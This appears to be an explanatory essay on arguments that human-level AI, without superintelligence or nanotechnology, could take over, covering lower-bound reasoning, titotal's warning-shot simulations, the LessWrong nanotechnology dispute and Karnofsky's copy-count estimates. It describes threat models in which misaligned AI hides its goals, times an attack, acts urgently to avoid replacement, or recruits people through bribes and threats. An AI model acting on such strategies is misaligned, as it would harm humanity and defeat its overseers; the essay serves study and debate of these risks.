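# Arguing that AI could take over without assuming superintelligence

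## What the strategy is and what a lower bound can show

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, suddenly or slowly, by force or by other means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recounts that as early as 1951, Alan Turing spoke of thinking machines that might "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell gave the idea its modern form in the 2000s and 2010s. The argument starts from a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. Such a system has a reason to hide its real goals until humans can no longer interfere.

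In the best-known version, the system is also a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. It became one through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. This made the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, short. The system takes over using an invention that no human has made, often molecular nanotechnology, which consists of hypothetical machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule.

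Many people stop listening at this point. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 post on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón complained that "sci-fi" elements of this kind were a common reason people did not take the risk seriously. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), thought the reaction reasonable. Writers posit "Godlike capabilities", and readers reply that no AI will have them. Skeptics (here, people who doubt that AI could overpower humanity, whatever they think of its other harms) can then dismiss the whole subject because they find the nanotechnology implausible.

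Some writers have therefore argued that the danger remains even without these extraordinary abilities. This is a weak-assumption argument, which grants AI fewer abilities than its author may expect AI to have. Instead of superintelligence, these writers usually assume human-level AI, which can do roughly the intellectual work that a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered hundreds of millions of copies of such a system instead of a single genius. Ricón's argument excludes advanced nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement and any power of persuasion beyond that of the best human con artist.

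Ricón made the plainer case partly because he expected it to reach more people. He also reasoned that an argument should use only the premises its conclusion needs. Every added premise could be false, so dropping one can never make the rest less likely to be true together. Ricón admits that AI without the speculative abilities poses a smaller risk than AI with them, so the more certain premises support a weaker conclusion.

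### The lower bound

The writer hopes to get a lower bound from the weaker conclusion, a claim that something is at least this large or this possible. Let W(c) be the chance that AI of capability c would win if it tried to take over the world. Suppose that W is monotonic, meaning that it never falls as c rises. Then showing that W is at least one in ten for human-level AI also shows that it is at least one in ten for all AI above human level. We can expect W to be monotonic because a more capable AI can follow any plan a less capable one could, and may find a better one.

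The research group Epoch AI applies the same step to technology in general in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Its example is a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. If someone could show that these AIs would develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. This method is attractive mainly because it yields a conclusion about superintelligence even though nobody knows how to model what a superintelligence would do.

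Epoch AI's version compares a billion human-level AIs with a billion stronger ones. If the human-level AIs win because there are hundreds of millions of them, that doesn't show that one superintelligence running on one cluster of machines would win. It might, but that takes a separate argument. The comparison also has to place the weaker and stronger AIs in the same conditions. Ricón observes that an AI in a small data center in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however clever it was. And if humans spend ten years hardening their computer networks while AI improves, the stronger AI at the end of the decade faces better defenses than the weaker AI did at the start.

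The inference also works in only one direction, since showing that human-level AI would lose does not show that superintelligence would. Epoch AI still sees some use in a negative result, because the two sides can learn from it which abilities they actually disagree about.

Nielsen adds that any route to catastrophe a human can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. Skeptics often ask for a concrete scenario, and on this view anyone who supplies one has given a weak-assumption argument, intentionally or not. "By definition" is a little hasty, though, because writing "the AIs then take control of the army" is much easier than doing it. A scenario with one such line may require abilities that its author hasn't noticed assuming.

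### Possible, likely, expected

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that takeover is possible at a given level of capability, meaning that AIs of that level win in some credible course of events. The second is that takeover is likely at that level. That requires developers to build such AIs, and the AIs to be misaligned, try to take over, and succeed against people trying to stop them. The third is a claim about what the author expects to happen.

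An author can hold any of these views without the others. Someone might think that human-level AI could overpower humanity but doubt that it will get the chance, because better AI will replace it within months, and expect the takeover to come from superintelligence. This is why an author may spend a whole essay on a scenario they do not think will happen.

Ricón assumes that developers build the AI, that all work on making it safe has failed, and that someone has given it the goal of making Earth inhospitable to life. He says he is not estimating how likely any of this is, so his essay can establish only that takeover is possible. The objection that nobody would give an AI such a goal is a fair point about likelihood, but it doesn't refute his conclusion. Readers make the opposite mistake at least as often, when they read an argument that something could happen and conclude that it probably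 will.

### Exploratory engineering

Engineering has a respectable history of arguments about what is possible, made before anyone has the means to do it. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology, named this practice exploratory engineering. Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Drexler's definition of it as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to "the time-bound consequences of human actions". The method resembles the first stage of ordinary design, except that nobody intends to build the thing yet.

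Drexler's favorite example is the rocket. In the early 20th century, nobody had the engineering and metalworking skill to build a large aerospace vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion well, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminum structure with reasonable accuracy. Drexler says in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) that this was enough for those who studied the matter to be confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. Their conclusion was a lower bound on what later technology could do. Better rockets than the ones on paper might well prove possible, but that would not have weakened the argument.

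According to Epoch AI, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his calculation in 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached space. He derived an equation for a rocket's motion and found that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would leave the engine fast enough for the rocket to escape Earth's gravity, while gunpowder would not. He did not have to guess who would pay for spaceflight or when, as a forecaster would have. Four decades without a spaceflight would have disproved a forecast that it would happen within ten years, but they were no evidence against his calculation. An error in the physics would have invalidated it immediately.

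Epoch AI concedes that it picked its successes, and that the record might look far less rosy with the failures included.

Other writers have since extended the method from rockets to AI. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard applied it to mathematical models of idealized agents, noting that this went slightly beyond Drexler's definition of the concept. They report that some kinds of agents built to maximize a reward will seize control of the reward signal, much as rats in 1950s experiments pressed a lever wired to their brains and stopped eating. Epoch AI wants people to pick a technology, state their assumptions about the AIs (how many there are, how fast they run, what machinery they control) and estimate how long those AIs would need to develop it.

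A weak-assumption argument for takeover works the same way. The author fixes the AI's abilities at a modest level and looks for a path to victory. But this stretches the method further than Muehlhauser and Hibbard did, because a takeover is a contest with people, and Drexler's definition leaves out human actions. People, unlike gravity, respond to threats, and Nielsen thinks that any sufficiently strong argument for the danger will probably change what they do in ways that avert it. A lower bound therefore has less authority here than in Tsiolkovsky's case, because it depends on assumptions about human behavior that can't be derived from physics.

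### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the bound applies to different readers. Ana and Ben agree that there is a 50 percent chance that developers will build human-level AI and, if they do, a 10 percent chance of a takeover while AI is still at that level. Ana thinks superintelligence is impossible, so her estimate of the total risk is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent.

Ben thinks that if human-level AI arrives and no takeover follows, there is a 40 percent chance that AI will later become superintelligent, and a 50 percent chance that it will take over if it does. The probability of human-level AI without a takeover is 45 percent, so superintelligence adds 0.45 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 9 percentage points, to Ben's probability of takeover, for a total of 14 percent.

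In general, let h be the chance of human-level AI and t the chance of a takeover at that stage. Let s be the chance that AI which has not taken over goes on to superintelligence, and u the chance of a takeover after that. Then

total risk = h × t + h × (1 − t) × s × u.

Ana sets s to zero, so everything after the plus sign disappears and only h × t remains. That product does not depend on any opinion about superintelligence or nanotechnology, and in this sense the weak case is a floor. Evidence about u, however good, will not change Ana's estimate. A writer who wants to change it has to argue about h and t.

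The arithmetic does not show that the 10 percent is correct. A sound argument that human-level AI could win shows only that t is greater than zero. If t were one in a million, Ana's risk would be one in two million, and she could reasonably worry about other things instead. Most of the real disagreement is about the size of t, and showing that AI could win does not settle it.

### Where monotonicity can fail

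Even a convincing argument that human-level AI could win, given time to prepare, does not show how often it would win in practice, because the AI might strike before it is ready. If it strikes early and fails, the attempt becomes what writers on AI risk call a warning shot, an attack that alerts people to the danger without destroying them.

Suppose the 50 percent chance of human-level AI divides up as follows. In 2 points of it, the AI takes over. In 18 points it tries too soon, fails, and frightens governments into stopping AI development for good. In the remaining 30 points it does not try. Ana's risk is now 2 percent. Ben's is 2 + 30 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 8 percent, down from 14. Ben's total must still be at least as large as Ana's, since he adds to her figure. The AIs in the example are no worse at winning a well-prepared war than before, so the mistake was to infer a particular value of t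 from "it could win". The failed attempts also reduce the risk from superintelligence.

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues that early failures of this kind are close to certain if many AIs are hostile. (Leeroy Jenkins is a video-game player who charged in while his team was still planning and got everyone killed.) In titotal's simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for, say, an 80 percent chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. Most of the AIs are therefore roughly correct, but the one with the lowest estimate attacks first. Over many runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never anywhere near ten. With only ten AIs, the most common time rose to 7.5 years, but the attack still came too early in almost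 every run. With three AIs, the first attack has a one in eight chance of not coming too early, if each AI is as likely to guess too high as too low.

In another version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. Later models need less preparation and are better at judging how much they need, but this doesn't help them much because the worse models get a head start. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and the median attacker moves 7.6 years too soon.

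titotal calls these toy models and warns against taking them as predictions. They also assume that the AIs make their mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model would presumably make much the same mistake, and then there is in effect a single estimate, with an even chance of being long enough. So the result depends on how varied the AIs are. titotal expects a great variety of them, trained in very different conditions.

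An AI might attempt a takeover that could fail because waiting may also be risky. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI which wants to survive, and knows that a new version will replace it, has reason to act urgently even if it might fail. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that developers may alter the AI's goals in further training or abandon the model for unrelated business reasons. The choice also depends on what the AI expects of its successors. According to *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, an AI has more reason to attempt a takeover that will probably fail if it expects nothing good from later systems, but it has reason to lie low if it expects a later misaligned AI to give it some of what it wants.

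On the other side, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* argues that only a narrow range of AIs could produce a warning shot, because weaker AIs couldn't do frightening damage and stronger ones would be too capable to fail. It adds that an AI within that range would probably realize it wasn't yet capable enough to succeed, and wait. This argument works well for an AI that judges its own strength accurately. It works much less well for the overconfident AI that titotal has in mind, and overconfidence is not rare among intelligent beings.

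A failed attack also has to make people act on the right problem. titotal cites September 11, which killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades, and Chernobyl, which held back nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that the United States responded to September 11 partly by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, and that research which makes viruses more dangerous continued after COVID. They argue that any clear disaster would almost have to come from an AI much dumber than a superintelligence. AI companies could then blame the human who misused it, or even say that the solution was smarter AI. titotal accepts a milder version of the worry, that a laughably bad attack might lull people into feeling safe.

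History supports both outcomes, so it is hard to say how much a warning shot would reduce the total. Still, the problem is most serious for arguments with weak assumptions. Human-level AIs that need years to gain power would almost certainly have clumsy predecessors, while a superintelligence that emerges suddenly may have none. A writer who relies on human-level AIs should therefore explain why an earlier, less capable AI would not alert people to the danger.

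### The motte and the bailey

Weak-assumption arguments also invite a complaint about honesty, often expressed in terms that the philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). A motte-and-bailey castle has a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by pleasant land, the bailey, which is enclosed by a ditch. People live in the bailey because the tower is dark and dank, retreat to the tower when attackers come in force, and return once the attackers give up. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a claim that its proponent wants to hold but cannot easily defend, and the motte is a duller claim that the proponent can defend but has less interest in holding.

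One of his cases is a book, *The Social Construction of Reality*, which explains early on that it means the social construction of belief. The title is exciting because it suggests that people construct reality, which would be astonishing. If anyone objects, the authors can fall back on the familiar claim that people construct their beliefs.

Shackel objects to "systematic vacillation", which means exploiting a strong claim when nobody is challenging it and retreating to a weak one when somebody is. Holding both claims at once is fine, since most people with a theory are surer of some parts than others. In a later post on the Practical Ethics blog, he remarked on how hard it is to convict people of intellectual wrongs, and critics who accuse writers on AI risk of vacillating face that difficulty. The same sentence, "even human-level AI could defeat us", can be either a lower bound or a motte,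 and readers can tell which only by looking at what else the author asks them to accept.

The test is whether the author's probability of catastrophe, urgency and preferred policy each rest on the weak claim or only on the strong one. A writer might put the risk at 90 percent, almost all of it from superintelligence. When a skeptic disputes the nanotechnology in the scenario, the writer answers that human-level AIs could win without it, then returns to 90 percent. This is a motte-and-bailey, because the weak claim cannot support that number. The writer could have avoided it by saying that the weak case justified perhaps 5 percent and that the other 85 points depended on further arguments that the skeptic was free to reject.

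The weak claim may support an author's policy even if it does not support the author's probability, because a 5 percent chance of losing control of the future would justify some very expensive precautions. Urgency is harder to support this way because it depends on dates, and an argument about what AI could do at a given level of capability does not establish when AI will reach that level.

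## The dispute over nanotechnology as an example

Long before Ricón left it out, molecular nanotechnology was a common example of how AI might win, and even some readers who accepted the danger disliked the example. One was a doctoral student in computational materials science who posted as leplen on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded. In *For FAI* (2013), leplen asked whether nanotechnology was "putting our best foot forward". (FAI means friendly AI, or AI that is safe for humanity.) Ricón later drew on the thread.

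leplen agreed that AI smarter than humans would be very hard to control, and could think of few objections to the idea that such AI was coming. Nanotechnology was another matter. Anyone who moves single atoms around has to work against strong binding energies, and the equations that predict how atoms behave get much harder to solve with every added particle. leplen compared the task to making any Lego structure you like by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. Perhaps a superintelligence could do it, but leplen doubted that a lack of cleverness was all that stopped chemists from doing it already.

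The example also seemed unnecessary to leplen, who thought that AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies. To do this, it would have to be only a little cleverer and more motivated than a typical human leader. This brief argument from weak assumptions came nine years before Ricón's.

Above all, leplen thought that the example put off scientists, because a writer who asserts without explanation things that physics is not known to allow sounds like a crank. leplen was nervous about showing the material to colleagues, and would have dismissed the whole subject as science fiction after reading about the step from smart computers to nanobots if Yudkowsky's other essays had not already earned some goodwill.

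### Burdensome detail

leplen guessed that writers were adding nanotechnology to make the future feel more plausible, a use of what the forum called burdensome detail. An added detail, like an added premise, can never make a story more probable, but the detailed story often feels more likely because it is easier to picture.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

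Let A be an AI takeover and N the use of nanotechnology to achieve it. Then

P(A and N) = P(A) × P(N given A) ≤ P(A).

A reader who gives an AI takeover a 10 percent chance, and expects nanotechnology to be the means in a fifth of those cases, should give the detailed story a 2 percent chance. A reader who commits the conjunction fallacy would give it more than 10 percent. leplen expected scientists to make the opposite mistake and reject the possibility of an AI takeover because they found the nanotechnology absurd.

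One commenter replied that people usually mentioned nanotechnology as a lower bound on what AI could do. Someone who says that AI could, for example, use nanotechnology is claiming only that nanotechnology *or* something about as powerful is possible, which is more likely than nanotechnology alone being possible. Another commenter counted a dozen such possibilities and concluded that at least one would probably work.

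How much this helps depends on how the possibilities are related. If twelve technologies each have an independent 10 percent chance of working, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one works. But they may all depend on the same thing, such as whether a clever enough designer can skip years of experiments. Then they could all fail together, and the chance that at least one works might be little better than 10 percent.

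In an extreme example from the thread, one commenter imagined AI using a spinning hard drive to build machinery on the scale of atomic nuclei. They admitted this was almost certainly impossible, but said there were thousands of equally outlandish ideas and AI needed only one of them to work. Another commenter compared this reasoning to that of a financial adviser who recommends buying a great many lottery tickets.

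### The replies on LessWrong

Several people thought leplen had misread the motive. They said Yudkowsky and others talked about nanotechnology because they believed it was possible and that AI would probably use it. If so, a writer who left it out for the sake of publicity would be giving readers a less accurate account of what he expected.

Yudkowsky replied to the complaint about neglected physics that *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book on nanotechnology, had plenty of physics in it and that people had already had this discussion. The book grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an exchange with the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler maintained that his proposal rested on well-established physical principles. The LessWrong user shminux told leplen to address the book's technical arguments one by one rather than merely offer a contrary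 opinion.

leplen had read only the first chapters of the thesis by then, and pointed to Smalley as an eminent opponent. Smalley had argued that a machine for placing atoms would need fingers too fat for the job. According to Drexler, nobody had proposed such fingers, so Smalley was attacking a straw man. A commenter added that the US National Academy of Sciences had reviewed Drexler's ideas in 2006 without treating Smalley's critique as decisive or giving the ideas much of an endorsement. It had suggested more experiments.

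But leplen's main answer was that a point might be settled for Yudkowsky and still be unsettled for his audience, and that it was best to start from what readers already believed. leplen's example was a theorem from quantum mechanics, about fifty years old, that the lowest energy of a system of atoms can be determined exactly without knowing its wave function. The theorem sounds false, so a writer who asserted it without a citation would lose careful readers. Nanotechnology was controversial even on LessWrong, where people were unusually sympathetic to futuristic ideas, so it was presumably less popular elsewhere.

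Yudkowsky was suspicious of this move and described a pattern in which someone calls a claim unsupported, learns that it has a great deal of support, and then says that mentioning it is still bad publicity. He wanted leplen to say "oops" before changing the subject. leplen protested that the thread had been about publicity from its title onward. Yudkowsky had a point, since the original post also spent a long paragraph on binding energies and Lego. But leplen had nothing to retract, because he did not accept that Drexler's book was massive support.

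I think the most useful answer in the thread came from a commenter who had tried to make a career in nanotechnology between about 1997 and 2003. The commenter wrote that Drexler had the physics right, but that the engineering effort was harder to judge, and that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily AI could build the machines went well beyond Drexler's. *Nanosystems* is exploratory engineering, and like Tsiolkovsky's calculation, it can show that a machine is possible but not how soon anyone could build it. The timing matters because an AI that needs nanotechnology to win has to get it before people notice and respond.

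Other commenters argued that life already proves molecular machinery is possible, since cells assemble complicated structures from molecules and bacteria can copy themselves in twenty minutes. Skeptics answered that cells cannot build just anything. One gave the example of a ham sandwich. The lettuce would be the hardest part to assemble, and the easiest way to make a leaf may well be to grow a lettuce.

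leplen's alternative of politics and manipulation also came under attack. One critic called it "extremely human-parochial". Human minds specialize in manipulating other humans, so to a human this seems the easy way to gain power, while an AI might find it easier to design machines. leplen replied that humans control a great many resources, which makes them useful to a young AI whatever its final goal is. An AI that humans had programmed would also probably think more like them than most possible minds would. Someone else observed that corn gets humans to kill its parasites without being clever at all.

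The critic was right that nobody knows which route a very alien mind would find easiest. But leplen needed only to show that the political route was possible, because an AI with a better route would be even more dangerous.

### Advocacy and truth-seeking

A few days later, another commenter complained that the thread had mixed up the question of how to win people over with the question of what AI would do. leplen's discomfort was decent evidence about how other scientists would react, but very weak evidence about chemistry. Anyone who had read *Nanosystems* and still believed in it would want to know where the book went wrong.

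The same commenter considered what would follow if leplen were wrong about the science but right about the publicity. If the same precautions make sense whether or not AI can develop nanotechnology, leaving nanotechnology out of the argument does no harm. If nanotechnology requires different precautions, leaving it out could be a mistake, because people persuaded by the milder story might oppose the measures the real danger required.

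A less scrupulous defender of the example pointed out that people often say AI is just a computer, will always need humans and therefore will never kill them. Nanotechnology gives them an easy way to imagine how this could be false. The defender suggested asking anyone who objects that nanotechnology may be impossible whether they would bet the human species on that, and then adding that it doesn't matter, because a more sophisticated argument leads to the same conclusion. Another commenter warned that a speaker whose bad argument is refuted loses whatever credibility they had.

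This closely resembles Shackel's motte-and-bailey. It also concedes what leplen wanted, because if nanotechnology doesn't matter to the conclusion, the speaker could have started with the other argument.

### Yudkowsky's lower bound

Yudkowsky kept the example in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. His "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would do it is a nanotechnology scenario. The AI gets unwitting people to make the first components, which lead to tiny machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He chose nanotechnology because he thought existing analysis had established a minimum for what it could do, and that this minimum was enough to make his point, though a superintelligence might well find something better.

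This is a different lower bound from the one in Karnofsky's or Ricón's argument. Let W, the AI's chance of winning, now depend on its technology T as well as its capability c, and suppose that W(c, T) is monotonic in both. Yudkowsky's claim is

W(superintelligence, the best it can invent) ≥ W(superintelligence, nanotechnology).

The mind is far above human level on both sides, and only the technology varies. The later weak-assumption arguments put a lower bound on the mind as well:

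W(superintelligence, the best it can invent) ≥ W(human-level AI, roughly existing technology).

A skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible can accept Yudkowsky's inequality without worrying, because it compares two situations that the skeptic believes will never arise. Accepting the second inequality would give the same skeptic reason to worry, unless its right-hand side is tiny.

Yudkowsky's bound also depends on the AI being able to get nanotechnology, which leplen had rated as less probable than superhuman AI. A reader who agrees with leplen will find nanotechnology, the supposedly modest part of the scenario, harder to believe than the superintelligence it is meant to illustrate.

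The old objection that even a superintelligence might not be able to predict how proteins fold is weaker since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky recalled critics raising this objection and said he heard it less often after AlphaFold 2. In 2013, leplen had been uncomfortable with phrases such as "cracks protein folding". However, a commenter at the time pointed out that predicting how a given protein folds is easier than finding one that folds the way you want. Even a designer who can do both still has to build the nanofactory.

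### Diamondoid bacteria

Yudkowsky called the machines in his scenario "diamondoid bacteria". titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, looked into them in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). A search of the scholarly literature found no uses of the phrase, and the earliest use titotal could find anywhere was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement around AI risk, had cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss the subject. Joe Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, had listed the phrase among the things that made the risk feel unreal to him. Both reacted much as leplen had predicted, though two readers are too few to generalize from.

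The phrase had real research behind it. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, following Drexler, led the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to build objects by pressing reactive molecules into place with a mechanical tool. They chose diamond-like carbon as their material because it is strong and stiff, and they hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

One of their papers simulated what looks like the simplest step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and lets go. At this scale a tool cannot grip the atoms by friction, so it has to bond to them. titotal compares this to a bricklayer who glues his hand to a brick, glues the brick to the wall, and then rips his hand away, which may bring the brick with it. In the simulation, the carbon atoms came away with one version of the tool four times out of five, and with another version every time. Two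 tools that touched could also fuse together. A later paper by the project used a better simulation and found that the first of these versions worked every time, which titotal thought unlikely.

The project had one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had a few blurry images of the surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether the atoms had gone where they should. The team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and built a mechanical switch on the scale of atoms. titotal found hardly any work on the diamond method after 2013.

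Moriarty told titotal that Yudkowsky's scenario was very far off, because nobody had yet built even a basic three-dimensional structure with this kind of instrument. titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happened at all. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that it would arrive by 2010.

The project is good evidence that the technology involves many difficulties that a theorist would not foresee. But it was small and poorly funded, so its failure does not show that the technology is impossible, and titotal does not claim that it does. Biological machinery works with other materials, and titotal was much more impressed by progress with DNA structures.

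### Could superintelligence do it quickly?

Sixty years at the current rate may be a poor guide to how quickly AI could develop the technology. In the comments, one reader argued that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop it within a few years. This reader guessed that there was a 50 percent chance of some extremely powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5 percent chance that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal was more than 95 percent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was possible, but did not think a million superintelligences could invent nanotechnology in a year with the resources available on Earth.

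titotal's reason was experiments. Exact quantum calculations are out of reach for large systems, so a designer has to approximate and then test. If the AI employs people in a laboratory, the work goes at human speed. If it wants to do without them, it must first build an automated laboratory, which takes people and probably several years. The other reader thought that humans could simply serve as hands for the AIs, and that with an obedient nation to help, an automated laboratory might take less than a year. titotal doubted that so many people would keep the secret.

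The reader also argued that someone reasoning like titotal in 1600 would have declared flying machines impossible. titotal answered that a person in 1600 who put them at least a hundred years away would have been right. The reader replied that the person would have said five thousand years, because they wouldn't have foreseen how much research would speed up. Both acknowledged that they had no model that could settle the matter.

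The most important exchange for the takeover argument was about whether nanotechnology had to come before the takeover. The reader had never assumed that it did, and suggested that if it took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways of winning. titotal replied that nanotechnology developed after a takeover has no bearing on whether AI could use it to defeat humanity. This seems right, and it means that a defender of the takeover argument has to describe the other ways of winning.

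Yudkowsky's response was mainly about wording. He wrote that he had mostly switched to the term "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of known ways to build diamond structures. titotal objected that the new term didn't distinguish these bacteria from ordinary ones, which are also full of covalent bonds, and that nobody could use it to look up the underlying research. The two agreed that the old term caused trouble, but a vaguer term does not answer the objection that nobody knows how to build such bacteria.

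### Doing without it

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives some reasons why nanotechnology, though contentious, was attractive in arguments about AI takeover. With it, an AI could prepare in secret, strike everyone at once, and then manage without human workers or power stations. Ordinary robot factories are large and slow to build, and people who saw them going up could attack before they were finished. Leaving nanotechnology out therefore means the argument needs fewer doubtful premises, but the AI would have a harder fight.

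The same post suggests that skepticism about AI risk comes largely from combining two ideas that many people find improbable. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance, and nanotechnology a 25 percent chance if superintelligence arrives. For that reader, the chance of a story that requires both is 5 percent, before considering whether the AI would be hostile. The post concludes that scenarios involving neither are worth examining.

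In a 2025 discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes granted for the sake of argument that exotic nanotechnology does not exist, but he still assumed superintelligence. He argued that a misaligned superintelligence would remain extremely dangerous because it could quickly earn or steal money, break into computer systems, and get people to work for it by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. He said it could use these people to prevent rival AIs from emerging and to attack humanity with biological weapons.

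His opponent replied that the AI would be destroying what keeps it running, because chips and robots depend on power grids, spare parts and long supply chains, and the grid would fail within days or weeks of a collapse. Byrnes asked him to imagine that all humans had died, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could scavenge more chips and panels from abandoned houses, and each set would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels last for decades, so the AI would have plenty of time to learn to make new chips.

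The opponent had overlooked the solar panels. Once he took them into account, he agreed that the AI could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly. The example is more modest than Byrnes's main scenario, because the surviving AI is only as clever as a brilliant human. But Byrnes stipulated that the humans were gone, so the example shows at most that such an AI could survive after a superintelligence had defeated them.

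Byrnes also pointed out that Stalin had gained control of Russia with only human intelligence. Byrnes's opponent answered that Stalin had waited a long time, already held a powerful office, and made and broke alliances. The opponent expected a successful AI takeover to look much like that. He never denied that one could happen, but he thought the slower pace mattered a great deal for policy because it would give people time to monitor and restrict AI.

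That is relevant to the 2013 question of whether leaving out nanotechnology does harm. Someone who expects AI to develop nanotechnology in weeks but publicly argues the slower case because it sounds more respectable may win support for precautions they privately expect to fail.

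## Karnofsky's argument from a large population of human-level AIs

The AI in Byrnes's example had the planet to itself. In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat a humanity that is alive and fighting back. By defeat he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not just mislead or manipulate people.

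Karnofsky was writing for readers who find the idea of AI going to war with humans comical. He first briefly summarizes the superintelligence case, which he takes from Bostrom, and tells readers who already accept it that they can skip ahead. For the others, he assumes AIs with roughly human abilities instead. He thinks they could still win, because they might come to outnumber humans and control more resources.

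Karnofsky went further in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. He was happy to assume in every discussion of AI risk that nothing will ever be more capable than the most capable humans. He did not rule out superintelligence, but he thought disputes about what it could do were sidetracking people. His host, Rob Wiblin, regretted that he and others had talked so much more about AIs' intelligence than about their numbers.

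### Who would win, before why they would fight

Karnofsky postpones the usual first question of why an AI would attack anyone. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that can do research, make plans and work together to overthrow humanity. Then he asks who would win. He compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. These people would worry us even though they couldn't physically attack anyone.

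Karnofsky thinks readers who accept this should already be worried, before they hear anything about how an AI might acquire goals of its own. Few things on Earth could end civilization if they tried, and if we are about to build another, he thinks we should ask why it *wouldn't* be dangerous. He expects that he and readers who don't accept this will talk past each other in almost any conversation about AI.

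This order lets a skeptic judge whether AIs could win without first settling whether machines can want things. But a group's ability to win if it tried is not generally a reason to worry. People under forty could presumably overpower everyone older, but older people don't worry about this because they know a lot about what young people want. Karnofsky has to answer that we know much less about what AIs will want, and he does so in the interview, where he says that developers have little insight into whether their systems have goals or what those goals would be. That is a reasonable worry, but it is an argument about motives, which the essay had set aside.

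### Three hundred million copies

The numbers depend on software costing far more to develop than to run. Microsoft spent a fortune on Windows, for example, but one person can run it for almost nothing. Similarly, a developer needs an enormous amount of computing power to train an AI but only a little to run each copy. Once training ends, the developer can use the same machines to run many copies.

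Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy, once trained, uses 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run a single copy for

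10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. Since the copies can run in parallel, the developer could run several hundred million of them for a year each.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. The same machines can run 317 million copies at a time if it took a year, or about 1.3 billion if it took three months.

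Karnofsky notes that several hundred million is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at 5 billion. These comparisons understate how much work the AIs could do, because they count copies instead of hours. A copy that never sleeps works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so 317 million copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees.

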